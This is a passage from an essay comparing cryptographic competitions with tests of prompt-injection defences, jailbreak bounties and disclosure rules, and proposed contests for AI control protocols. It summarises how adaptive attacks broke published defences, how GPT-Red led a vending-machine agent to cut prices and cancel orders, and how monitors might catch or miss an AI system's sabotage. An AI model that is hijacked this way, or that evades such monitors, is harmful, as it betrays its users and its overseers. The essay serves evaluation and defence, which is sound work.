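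The designers' lack of effort probably explains more of the gap. Half of the successful searches against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 14 attempts or fewer, which any research group could have made. Schneier's remark that anyone can invent a system he cannot break applies to inventors who have seriously tried, and many of these designers seem not to have. But effort is hard to separate from incentives, because people who badly want to find a flaw will usually make more than 14 attempts.

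Opening a defence to the public increases the effort spent attacking it only if skilled people take part. Journals and conferences could get much of the same benefit more cheaply by requiring designers to run a strong adaptive attack before publication. Nasr and colleagues point out that designers are often in the best position to find weaknesses in their own work, and advise them to spend some time attacking it by hand.

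The retesters also had the advantage of moving last, since they could use newer models to study defences the designers had already settled on. The retest measured part of this advantage for MELON on Meta's Llama 3.3. The search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the design and in 95% with it, so most of its success didn't depend on that information. The human participants knew nothing about the defences.

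Attackers keep this advantage in a public attack period, but they use it before anyone relies on the defence, so the designers can still repair or withdraw it. Attackers can return with better models after the period ends, so neither kind of test can show that a defence will keep working.

### Objections, and defences that have held up

It is unclear whether any of the designers have published a response to the retest. Some could fairly object that they had only claimed to stop known attacks. They could also argue that a filter is useful if it stops careless attackers, which Nasr and colleagues accept. But users who read "near zero" would reasonably have expected stronger protection.

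*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks against each defence and confirms the main finding on another model. The more promising results since then have come from defences that do not rely on a model's judgement.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks designed to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was an ordinary program that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This was a favourable case because the program could search for a known secret. Recognising a harmful action is usually harder.

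Progent is a defence that checks each action an agent attempts against explicit rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that it lowered the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. Their adaptive attack, designed to beat the defence, succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Such an attack should do at least as well as a standard one, so the low rate may be due more to a weak attack than to Progent. The agent also used a small, weak model, and in one of the three simulated workplaces no attack succeeded even without the defence.

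Progent also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack, from 45% to 27%. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds its security tools on the same approach, call their result one small data point and say that defences of this kind, including CaMeL, still lack a strong independent test.

This approach is relevant to control protocols because many of them also restrict what an AI system may do. A rule that an agent cannot get around by persuasion seems a better foundation than a second model that might be misled. But someone has to write the rules, and strict rules make the agent less useful.

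### GPT-Red and the case for insiders

In the retest, outsiders had better attacks than the designers had used, but sometimes the designer has the best attacker. On 15 July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find prompt injections and jailbreaks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model practised against many defending models that were learning at the same time, so that each side had to keep improving. The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the equivalent stage of its commercial models, which few outsiders could afford.

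OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its products but keeps it separate from them. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), this keeps the model's malicious capabilities away from adversaries. Constantin (2026) writes more dramatically, in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, that the model works too well to release.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in scenarios from Gray Swan's competition on hidden instructions. It reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. Wallace and colleagues describe this as a comparison of average success rates, so the human figure would count many failed attempts. It is unlikely to be the share of scenarios that participants broke between them, because in the original competition they broke even the most resistant model in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%.

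GPT-Red could also try out its attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting a final one. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the humans without this access and much better with it. Wallace and colleagues add that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

GPT-Red is nevertheless a strong attacker outside these scenarios. It practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and then attacked the real agent. It made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

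In-house testing can also lead directly to repairs. OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser after its automated red teaming found a new class of attacks. After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the Gray Swan dataset, and GPT-Red's own success rate in those scenarios fell below 4%. The second result is weaker evidence of robustness, because GPT-5.6 had trained against the same attacker. It resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks when tested on attack types and scenarios held out of training.

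Google DeepMind provides stronger evidence that insiders can find attacks the public misses. By autumn 2026, attacks collected in Gray Swan's Arena worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, then used cooperating AI agents to attack Gemini 4 Argon. With up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, the agents succeeded in 34.

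Agents based on Gemini 4 Argon broke that model in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts, while agents based on weaker models broke it in at most about 3%. A company that tested with only the weaker attackers would have concluded that its model was almost completely secure.

These tests were not directly comparable with the Arena. The agents had to cause a harmless but unrelated action, which a model might guard against less carefully than theft, and the researchers had switched off the safeguards outside the model. Still, DeepMind published an unflattering result about its own company's product, so commercial incentives do not always prevent such results from being published.

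Outsiders would find it hard to repeat this work. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers withhold their adaptive attackers for fear of misuse. In a separate test on 80 scenarios, the only openly available attacker they could reproduce succeeded in two, while their own version succeeded in six. A control protocol that survives a public attack period may therefore have faced only the weaker attackers. If it survives GPT-Red or something similar, outsiders have to trust the company that ran the test. OpenAI could reduce that problem without releasing GPT-Red by running it on defences that outsiders choose, under conditions they set. It would first need to train GPT-Red to attack control protocols, since misleading an honest agent is different from getting a dishonest one past its monitor.

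## What attackers gain, and what they may publish

Academic cryptanalysts attack ciphers mostly for publications and the reputation that comes with them, so competition organisers get the work of some very good people without paying them. AI companies more often offer money, and they usually expect attackers to keep quiet about what they find.

### Publication as a reward

Bernstein thinks the academic reward also does harm. When somebody breaks an important system, cryptographers write papers about the attack and then about possible replacements, and they cite the failure to justify their grant applications. If they gave users "boring crypto" that worked and never needed an upgrade, readers and funders might lose interest in later research. The field benefits from a steady supply of breakable designs even if no individual wants a system to fail, so it has little reason to change the habits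 that produce them.

Designers also lose little when somebody breaks their work. Bernstein says they do not expect a break, and they gain a citation if one comes. Cryptographers customarily blame the system rather than its designers, so the worst outcome is brief embarrassment if the attack was too easy. Caution, however, makes publishing harder. A new cipher generally has to outperform older ones in some way to be worth a paper, and adding rounds for safety makes it slower. Extra checking also takes time away from the next paper.

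The earlier cases partly support the point about caution. SIKE's designers reduced their key sizes when the estimates of its security rose, and Rainbow's designers defended their parameters after Beullens's first attacks. But both teams were competing under rules that rewarded efficiency, so NIST's criteria may explain their behaviour just as well as academic publishing does. Sitawarin got one paper for helping to design the AI defence StruQ and another for helping to break it. Bernstein's argument predicts this, although the second paper also warned anyone relying on StruQ.

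AES is evidence against the broader claim about the field. It is about as boring as a cipher can be, but cryptographers still found work on stream ciphers, hash functions and authenticated ciphers, and they still publish attacks on versions of AES with fewer rounds. If journals accept attacks that threaten nobody, researchers can make a career without real failures. A quarter-century after NIST chose Rijndael as AES, users still don't have every cryptographic operation they need, though Bernstein suspects they eventually will.

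### Microsoft's prize for SIKE

Microsoft, whose researcher Craig Costello was on the SIKE team, offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version of the scheme. This version used a 217-bit prime, half the length of the prime in the smallest version the team submitted to NIST. Castryck and Decru's program broke it in less than five minutes on one processor core, according to Sutherland, a mathematician who prepared a live demonstration for a talk in August 2022.

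Curiosity seems to explain the break better than the prize does. Decru came across the idea while trying to extend SIDH, and the attack went well beyond what the challenge required. The money may have encouraged him and Castryck to finish the attack, but it was a weak incentive to start, because an expert who saw a 1% chance of success could expect to earn $500 for what might be a year's work.

The challenge was probably more useful for measuring attackers' progress. Anyone who recovers the secret can prove it by showing the answer, so no one has to judge whether the attack worked. Attackers may also break a reduced version before they can break the full scheme, which would give an early warning. SIKE's supporters got no such warning, because the same attack broke the small and large versions at once.

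### Anthropic's tests of its safeguards

AI companies pay mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get a model to answer many different forbidden questions. In 2024 Anthropic invited researchers to test safeguards it had not yet released, and offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test on similar terms. The safeguards were classifiers, filters that check what users type and what the model answers. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions with one technique, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused so many harmless requests, and needed so much computing power, that it might not have been practical.

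Anthropic then put an improved version online from 3 to 10 February 2025 and let anyone attack it. Participants had to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get all eight answers by any means, and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. No one got all eight answers in the first five days. Four participants did over the next two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid the four of them $55,000.

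Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The same number of people passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out anyone who did not. The prizes come to about $15 per hour of attack, and the 183 people in the earlier test apparently earned nothing. Some participants clearly had motives other than money, since they started before there was any to win. The successes came after the prizes were announced but also after several days of practice, so it is hard to tell how much the prizes contributed.

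In May 2025 Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 for a test of an updated system. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company kept the test invite-only so it could respond to submissions quickly. It later moved the participants to a similar programme for Claude Opus 4.

### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI offers its largest rewards for ordinary security flaws in its software. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced in March 2025 that the top payment would rise from $20,000 to $100,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a further increase in November 2026. The highest base payment stayed at $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. Rewards for less exceptional findings rose more, with the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more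 than quadrupling on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses.

OpenAI pays extra for a clear report with a reliable demonstration, because this helps its engineers find and fix the fault. Regular contributors can move up through five loyalty tiers with increasing bonuses. The company will also set aside money for short campaigns on newly launched features, which few outsiders will have tested.

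That programme does not cover tricking a model into misbehaving. OpenAI (2026) opened a separate safety bounty in March for some of these cases. It pays, for example, when an attacker's text takes over somebody's agent and makes it leak data or take a harmful action, provided the attack works at least half the time. This threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it is high. Many of the successful attacks in Gray Swan's 2026 competition failed when the organisers reran them. An attack that works one time in ten would miss the threshold but would be very useful to a criminal who could send it to thousands of agents.

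The safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI handles the most dangerous ones in a private programme, and in July it doubled that programme's reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). To earn it, a researcher has to defeat a fixed set of biological safety tests with a universal jailbreak. Researchers must apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI's highest payment for a software flaw is more than three times its reward for a technique that might help someone make a biological weapon. The difference may reflect competition from other buyers of software flaws more than the company's view of the dangers. None of these programmes has participants play an AI model that is trying to cause harm.

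### What to reward

Designers usually withdraw a cipher after one practical break. A second attack then adds little, so it makes sense to pay only the first person who succeeds. An AI company normally repairs the safeguard and keeps selling the model, so it needs to hear about the other weaknesses too. In Anthropic's public test, the first participant to get all eight answers did not have a universal jailbreak. If the company had stopped the test then, it would have missed the universal jailbreak found later, which was more serious.

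An organiser that pays for every distinct break has to decide which breaks are distinct. Gray Swan avoided much of this problem in 2025 by paying participants according to how many combinations of model and scenario they broke. However, this gave participants no reason to look for a second way to break the same combination.

Organisers also have to decide how to treat partial success. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, was disappointed that Anthropic's first test counted only universal jailbreaks, because a technique that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic had reason to care most about breadth, since causing serious harm often takes several steps. But a participant could have obtained nine of the ten answers without achieving a universal jailbreak, and readers could easily take "no universal jailbreak" to mean that the safeguards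 had stopped everything.

OpenAI may, at its discretion, pay smaller amounts for partial success against its biological safety tests, so participants cannot know in advance how much they would receive. Partial success is easier to judge in cryptography, where researchers can publish an attack on seven of a cipher's ten rounds and everyone can see how much of the cipher it broke.

None of the companies promises in its published terms to pay for a careful attempt that fails, even though Anthropic's evidence for its prototype consisted of more than 3,000 hours of failed attempts. Academic publishing rewards such attempts only slightly more. Martindale and Panny did publish their failed attempts to attack SIKE, but a cryptanalyst who spends a year finding nothing often ends up without a paper.

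A client who hires a security firm for a fixed period, as the Swiss government did for its voting system, pays whether or not the firm finds a flaw. OpenAI has also begun to bring in outside specialists, announcing on 2 November 2026 that researchers from the security company Cathedral would join its staff in using its models to attack its systems. Paying strangers who find nothing would be harder, because someone who had hardly tried could submit the same empty result. The organiser would need detailed records of what each person attempted.

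Independent judging is most important when success is a matter of degree. Anthropic used Claude to grade the answers in its public test. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. Most of the affected users tried again, and the company regraded the two who had passed seven questions, so these errors probably did not change the result.

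Anthropic itself decided which of the four successful jailbreaks was universal, and that decision determined who won the $20,000 and how bad the result looked for the company. There is no sign that Anthropic judged unfairly, and it paid more than it had promised. Still, an outside judge would have made the result easier to trust. Participants in Gray Swan's 2025 competition could appeal to experts from the UK AI Security Institute.

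An attacker may also keep a discovery or sell it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a warning from Anthropic that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it. A prize for the first success discourages waiting, because someone else may win it first. Academic credit has the same effect. Two groups independently found the attack on SIKE, and either would have risked losing the credit by waiting.

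A standing bounty can encourage people to delay reporting what they find if they expect the rewards to rise. Somebody who found a universal biological jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in June 2026 could have doubled the payment by reporting it after OpenAI's July announcement. OpenAI reduced this incentive when it raised its security bounties in November. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision and paid the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days.

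### Reporting a jailbreak

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave's main complaint is that people who find jailbreaks have nowhere safe to report them. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS Research, an AI safety non-profit, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Both look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better terms, but the rules they criticise are mostly public, so readers can check them.

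When the essay was published on 3 August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Anyone reporting a jailbreak that concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had to get into a private bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. It was unclear whether a researcher could warn a second company whose model had the same weakness.

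Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argued that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix and that users should report them through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found that they could report individual answers but not describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence that its model would give instructions for building a chemical weapon, and had received only an automated reply.

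Researchers may break a company's terms of use just by testing for harmful answers, and the legal protection companies offer people who report security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. The companies grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to play down the results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some would rather not receive reports, because a record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence.

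They ask the companies for four changes:

- Non-disclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. Researchers should also be free to inform governments and other affected companies.
- Companies should publish their grading criteria, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert.
- They should accept reports all year and on many kinds of harm.
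- They should regularly share data on jailbreaks and repairs with each other.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports and warn all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would pay researchers with the companies' money and help them publish after a limited period of secrecy. It would also release statistics on how common and serious jailbreaks are and how long each company takes to fix them. They model it on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

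*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) had presented a related proposal, a paper by 34 authors calling for legal protection for researchers and a shared reporting system. A group from several American universities has since built FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (MIT AI Risk Initiative) describes it as a working demo. Its usefulness will depend on whether AI companies respond to the reports.

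The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the NSA, reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models, rate their severity and authorise publication. Neither agency has a product to protect. But the NSA also collects intelligence, and its involvement in DES and Dual EC gives outsiders reason to doubt that it would always publish an attack it could use.

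The companies do not seem to have answered the essay publicly. OpenAI had partly met one demand a few weeks earlier, when it replaced its short biological bounty campaigns with a continuous programme, but it kept the non-disclosure agreement. Its November increase did not address the complaint because it applied to security flaws.

Anthropic has been more open about jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders receive no payment, but they may tell other affected companies and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly forced the model offline within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak. The type of harm may also be a factor, since software owners can often fix the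 flaws that a cyberattack would use, while there is no comparable fix for a biological weapon.

### Why full publication is contested

An attack on a candidate in a cryptography competition usually endangers nobody, because few people use the candidate yet. Cryptographers can therefore publish every detail and let others check the work. A jailbreak works on a product already in use, and people who could never have found it themselves may be able to use it. It may also work on other companies' models, so publishing it can remain dangerous after the first company fixes its own. Only the companies can fix their models, and the people a misused model might harm can't protect themselves by installing an update.

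Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks has four measures, one of which is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but it means that a finder can raise a jailbreak's severity rating by publishing it, and that the hardest discoveries, which would earn the most credit in cryptography, get the lowest score on this measure.

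Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot tell how often a company's safeguards fail, and other developers may not learn that they have the same weakness. Strict terms can drive away the people a company most wants to hear from. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many jailbreakers publish their findings on the social network X instead of signing an agreement that would silence them indefinitely.

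Anthropic follows more open rules for ordinary software. For flaws it finds in other people's programs, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of sharing the details after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days otherwise. The schedule can change if a patch comes earlier or there is a compelling security reason. In its own security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but they must first wait for its written confirmation.

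Biological jailbreaks arguably call for stricter rules, because a technique that one company has blocked might still work elsewhere or suggest a new one. This risk justifies withholding the prompts and answers, but it is a much weaker reason to hide that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long it took to fix. When OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, they withheld the methods but told the public that the weaknesses existed.

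## Which features of a cipher competition carry over to control protocols

A failed attack on a cipher is informative because six conditions usually hold. The design is public and stays fixed, and everyone agrees in advance what counts as a break. Capable people want to find a break and have enough time to try. The judge has no stake in the result, and attackers can publish their findings without putting anyone at risk.

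Control protocols meet some of these conditions much better than others, and there is little direct experience to go on.

### Contests for control protocols so far

Nobody appears to have held an open competition for control protocols like the one that selected AES, or to have published a proposal for one. The closest events are hackathons, in which teams build and test something within a few days.

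Redwood Research, a non-profit whose 2023 paper set out the basic method for evaluating control protocols, organised an early competition with Apart Research. *The practical imperative for AI control research* draws on that event to explain why control research suits a competition. Teams can see their protocols fail and quickly build better ones, people from computer security bring ideas that machine-learning researchers lack, and everyone can measure progress in numbers, such as how often a monitor catches sabotage. These are good reasons to hold a contest, but they mostly concern inventing protocols, and a few days of attack give little reason to trust a protocol that survives.

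Two more hackathons followed in 2026. *AI Control Hackathon 2026* announced a three-day online event in March that required no experience in AI safety. The other lasted a week in June, and Horizon Omega's *AI Control Hackathon 2026 retrospective* (2026) reports that about 50 people came and formed eight teams. Teams could build monitors or whole protocols, attack them, or extend the simulated workplace used for testing. One track asked participants to break an existing protocol and propose a repair. The prizes totaled $1,100 in cash and $400 in computing credits, and the top three prizes all went to teams that built monitors.

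If all 50 people had worked full time, they would have put in about 2,000 hours, split between building and attacking. Participants in Anthropic's public test of its safeguards spent about 3,700 hours on attacks alone.

### The cases compared

| Case | Fixed, public design | Agreed definition of a break | Capable, motivated attackers | Time | Judge | Safe to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
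| AES | Yes | Yes | Yes, including rival designers | 28 months | NIST, which had no entry | Yes |
| eSTREAM | Mostly, with some repairs | Yes | Yes, but few for 34 designs | 36 months, too short for F-FCSR-H | Expert committee | Yes |
| CAESAR | Mostly | Yes | Yes, but few for 56 designs | 59 months | Expert committee | Yes |
| Rainbow and SIKE | Mostly; Rainbow's parameters grew | Mostly; NIST left open which operations count | Yes, but few knew SIKE's mathematics | Broken in months 50 and 55 | NIST | Yes |
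| HAWK | Yes | Yes | Yes, with AI systems | Broken after about two years of review | NIST, and code that anyone could run | Yes |
| Swiss Post, 2019 test | Public code, restrictive terms | Yes, within a narrow scope | Mixed | Four weeks | Firm working for the government | After a delay |
| Gray Swan, 2025 contest | No, closed and anonymous models | Yes, for each scenario | Mixed, with a few very strong | Four weeks | AI judge, with appeals to government experts | In part |
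| Control hackathon, June 2026 | Partly; teams also built new protocols | Scores for safety and usefulness | About 50 people on all sides | One week | A sponsor supplied judges | Yes, at this scale |

The cipher competitions did best on public designs and safe publication, which are probably the hardest conditions for an AI company to meet.

### Berson on AES and nuclear hot lines

Cryptographers have already considered whether the method of the AES competition would work elsewhere. In *The AES Project*, Berson (2020) asked what it could teach people who build nuclear command systems, particularly hotlines between hostile governments. Berson is a former president of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, so he knew many of the AES participants.

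He attributes its success to a clear vision, explicit requirements, trust among the participants and an existing community. Trust and community help explain some of the table's entries, though they hardly appear in it. Some NSA staff badly wanted to enter their own cipher. The agency's leaders decided against it because the NSA was advising NIST on the choice, and even the appearance of a conflict of interest would have damaged trust in the process.

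The competition offered no prize money. In Berson's view, people entered for fun and for what winning might do for their careers. At the first conference, Richard Schroeppel, who had entered a cipher himself, broke a rival cipher, MAGENTA, from the audience while its designers were still presenting it.

Berson leaves open whether the method would work for hot lines. He asks whether the participants could agree on requirements, whether they could trust one another when each might want to spy on the line, and whether governments could resist subverting the project. He gives a cautious yes only to the question about community, because the cryptographers probably know each other already, though the military and policy people from hostile countries do not. He also doubts that a new hot line needs new cryptography. If it doesn't, a contest between ciphers would not address the difficult part.

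His questions are at least as hard to answer for control protocols. A company that entered a protocol, supplied the model and advised the judges would have the conflict of interest that the NSA avoided. The size of the research community is more promising. *ControlConf 2026* (2026) reports that 200 researchers, engineers and policy people attended a conference on AI control in April, about as many as came to each AES conference. But the formal study of AI control is about three years old, whereas by 1998 cryptographers had been meeting at IACR conferences for 16 years and had learned much of their craft by attacking DES.

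### Models that change within months

A company could publish most of a control protocol, including its code, the monitor's instructions and the procedure for human reviewers. Kerckhoffs's advice to assume that the enemy knows the system applies well here, since the possible enemy is an AI that works inside the protocol and may have read about it.

A control protocol's strength depends on both the model it restrains and the model that monitors it, and a developer may replace both within months. After a year of failed attacks on one pair of models, outsiders would know fairly little about the next pair.

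Buyers of security products have had this problem for decades. Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating such products against stated security requirements. In *Faulty criteria*, Kash (2007) complained that US government buyers increasingly had to choose between a tested product that was out of date and a current one that was untested.

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the cybersecurity expert Stewart Baker goes back further, to the 1960s, when several people could first use one computer at the same time and defence agencies worried about who might see their classified data. Many experts thought the answer was to set security standards and test systems against them. Baker calls the result "at best a partial success", though he knows of nothing better, and he thinks AI standards may fail in similar ways.

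Baker's study was one of those Microsoft commissioned on testing in eight fields. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* contrasts two approaches. Aircraft and medicines must pass strict tests before release, which gives strong assurance but is slow to adapt. In cybersecurity and banking, testers often try to learn about risks instead of deciding whether to approve a product, because a system's safety depends heavily on its surroundings. Microsoft sells AI and would benefit from the lighter approach, but the distinction is useful. The AES competition ended with an approval that has lasted for 25 years. A public attack on a control protocol would be more like a bank's stress test, because its result would describe only one version and soon go out of date.

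Some of the evidence would last longer than that. If a protocol blocks an AI system from opening certain files, finding a way around the block, or failing to after a long search, probably doesn't depend much on which model is used. Evidence about a monitor's judgement goes out of date faster. If AI systems did more of the attackers' work, as they did against HAWK, an organiser could keep the results more current by repeating the search for each new model.

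An organiser can also choose a target that doesn't change. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) describes how, in August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new vulnerabilities in two models whose weights anyone could download. OpenAI cannot alter the copies people have already downloaded, so researchers can keep attacking the same models for years. A protocol built around such a model could satisfy the first condition almost as well as a cipher does. But the protocols that matter most will be built around companies' newest models, which outsiders can't download.

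### Access to a company's system

A cryptanalyst can get everything needed to attack AES from a published document. To attack a company's control protocol as deployed, an outsider would need the model, the monitor, the internal tools and probably records of ordinary work. The company has strong reasons to refuse to share these materials, because they include trade secrets and customers' data, and the model's weights are worth stealing.

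Contest organisers have partly solved this by running participants' work on their own machines. In Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, teams submitted programs that predicted whether an AI system had answered a question correctly. The platform tested the programs on answers it had never released. Attackers could similarly send their attempts to a protocol on the company's servers, but they would see only what the company showed them and might miss flaws like the one in Swiss Post's shuffle proof, which researchers found by reading the code.

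*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make tests of proprietary models more trustworthy. Such an environment could in principle let outsiders test a model without receiving a copy of it or revealing their questions to the company. This works best for a benchmark, a standard set of test questions that testers run once. Attackers usually need to explore the system, watch how the defence reacts and change their plans, so they would need much wider access for much longer.

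The remaining option is to give a few trusted outsiders full access. At the April conference, two speakers from the evaluation organisation METR discussed third-party control evaluations and red teams that work inside a company. An invited team with full access may well find more flaws than a thousand strangers would without it. But the company chooses the team, which brings back one of the problems with designer-run red teaming.

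### Failure as a rate

Control researchers already agree on roughly what to measure. At the June hackathon, participants compared runs in which the AI system worked honestly with runs in which it attempted sabotage, and scored each protocol for safety and usefulness. They set their monitors to flag about 1% of honest actions, so nobody could win with a monitor that flagged everything.

In a related contest, Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* invited teams to collect lies told by language models, which other teams would then try to detect. The organisers settled on a definition of lying that contestants can use, though it is open to philosophical dispute. Under the contest's rules, a model lies if it states something it believes to be false, and the organisers infer its beliefs from what it says consistently when nothing is pushing it to lie.

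The harder problem is that a control protocol's failure rate depends on the setting, whereas an attack on AES works the same way whatever the message contains. A monitor that catches nearly all sabotage in short programming tasks may do much worse when monitoring a week of office work. *Recent Redwood Research project proposals* points out that comparisons of control protocols had each used a single setting, so nobody knew whether the rankings would hold in others.

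A computer security rating can mislead people if it leaves out the setting it applies to. Microsoft's Windows NT received C2, a respected US government security rating. Schneier, in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, notes that the rating applied only to a configuration with no network connection and no removable disks. Few customers are likely to have used Windows NT that way.

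Designers of control protocols could include the setting in their claims. For example, they could claim that a protocol keeps undetected sabotage below a certain rate, for a named kind of work and against an attacker with stated knowledge and resources. An attacker who exceeded that rate under those conditions would refute the claim, much as a cryptanalyst refutes a claimed security level. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* describes a similar suggestion for monitors. Participants wanted researchers to report how strong an attack a monitor had withstood instead of whether it had passed.

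Precise claims would make the results clearer but narrower. A company with ten kinds of work would need ten claims, and attackers would have to divide their time among them, as cryptanalysts did among the 56 entries to CAESAR.

### What 10,000 failed attempts prove

Suppose people make 10,000 attempts against a protocol and all of them fail. Statisticians have a standard rule for this case. If each attempt independently has the same probability p of success, the chance that n attempts all fail is

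(1 − p)^n.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all 10,000 attempts fail, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.03%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of 10,000 failures in a row would be about one in 22,000.

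Whether 0.03% is low enough depends on how many attempts the real attacker gets. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would give a 26% chance of at least one success. An AI system might get far fewer attempts, because people could shut it down after the first one they caught. It might get many more if the protocol blocks suspicious actions without anybody investigating them.

The attempts in a contest are also rarely independent, and a few people may make most of them, as in Gray Swan's 2026 competition. If 50 people make all 10,000 attempts and each only tries variations on one idea, it is more accurate to count 50 attempts, which raises the upper limit from 0.03% to about 6%.

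The most important limitation is that the result covers only attacks like those people tried. Suppose somebody tries 10,000 random codes on a lock with a six-digit code. There is a 99% chance that none of them will open it, and the person can then correctly conclude that random guesses succeed less than 0.03% of the time. A burglar who has found the code on a piece of paper will still get in at the first attempt. An intelligent attacker looks for a similar shortcut, and the rule doesn't show whether one exists. Random guesses at SIKE's secret keys, however many, would not have hinted at the attack that eventually recovered them in an hour.

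For the same reason, statisticians and cryptanalysts would react differently to a single success. If one of the 10,000 attempts had worked, a statistician would raise the upper limit on the success rate only from 0.03% to about 0.05%. A cryptanalyst would want to know whether the attack works again. If it does, the protocol fails against anyone who knows the attack, and the other 9,999 attempts no longer matter much.

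The rule is still useful for accidents, for attackers who don't adapt, and for false alarms, where nobody is choosing the hardest cases. Horizon Omega reports that the winners of the June hackathon showed that a monitor can flag fewer than 1% of honest actions in a small test even when its true false-alarm rate is 1% or higher. By the same arithmetic, a monitor would need to process about 300 honest actions without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 1%.

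### People standing in for an AI adversary

Cipher designers worry mostly about human adversaries, such as intelligence agencies. Academic cryptanalysts resemble these adversaries quite closely because they have similar training and use the same mathematics. The adversary in a control protocol would be an AI system, while the contestants in a control competition are people or models that researchers have told to play the attacker.

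People differ from AI systems in ways that could make them better or worse attackers. They may have more ideas, or at least different ones, and as a group they did better than the search program in the retest of published defences. But they work slowly and can't read a million lines of code in an afternoon. They also have to imagine how the protocol looks to an AI system operating under it.

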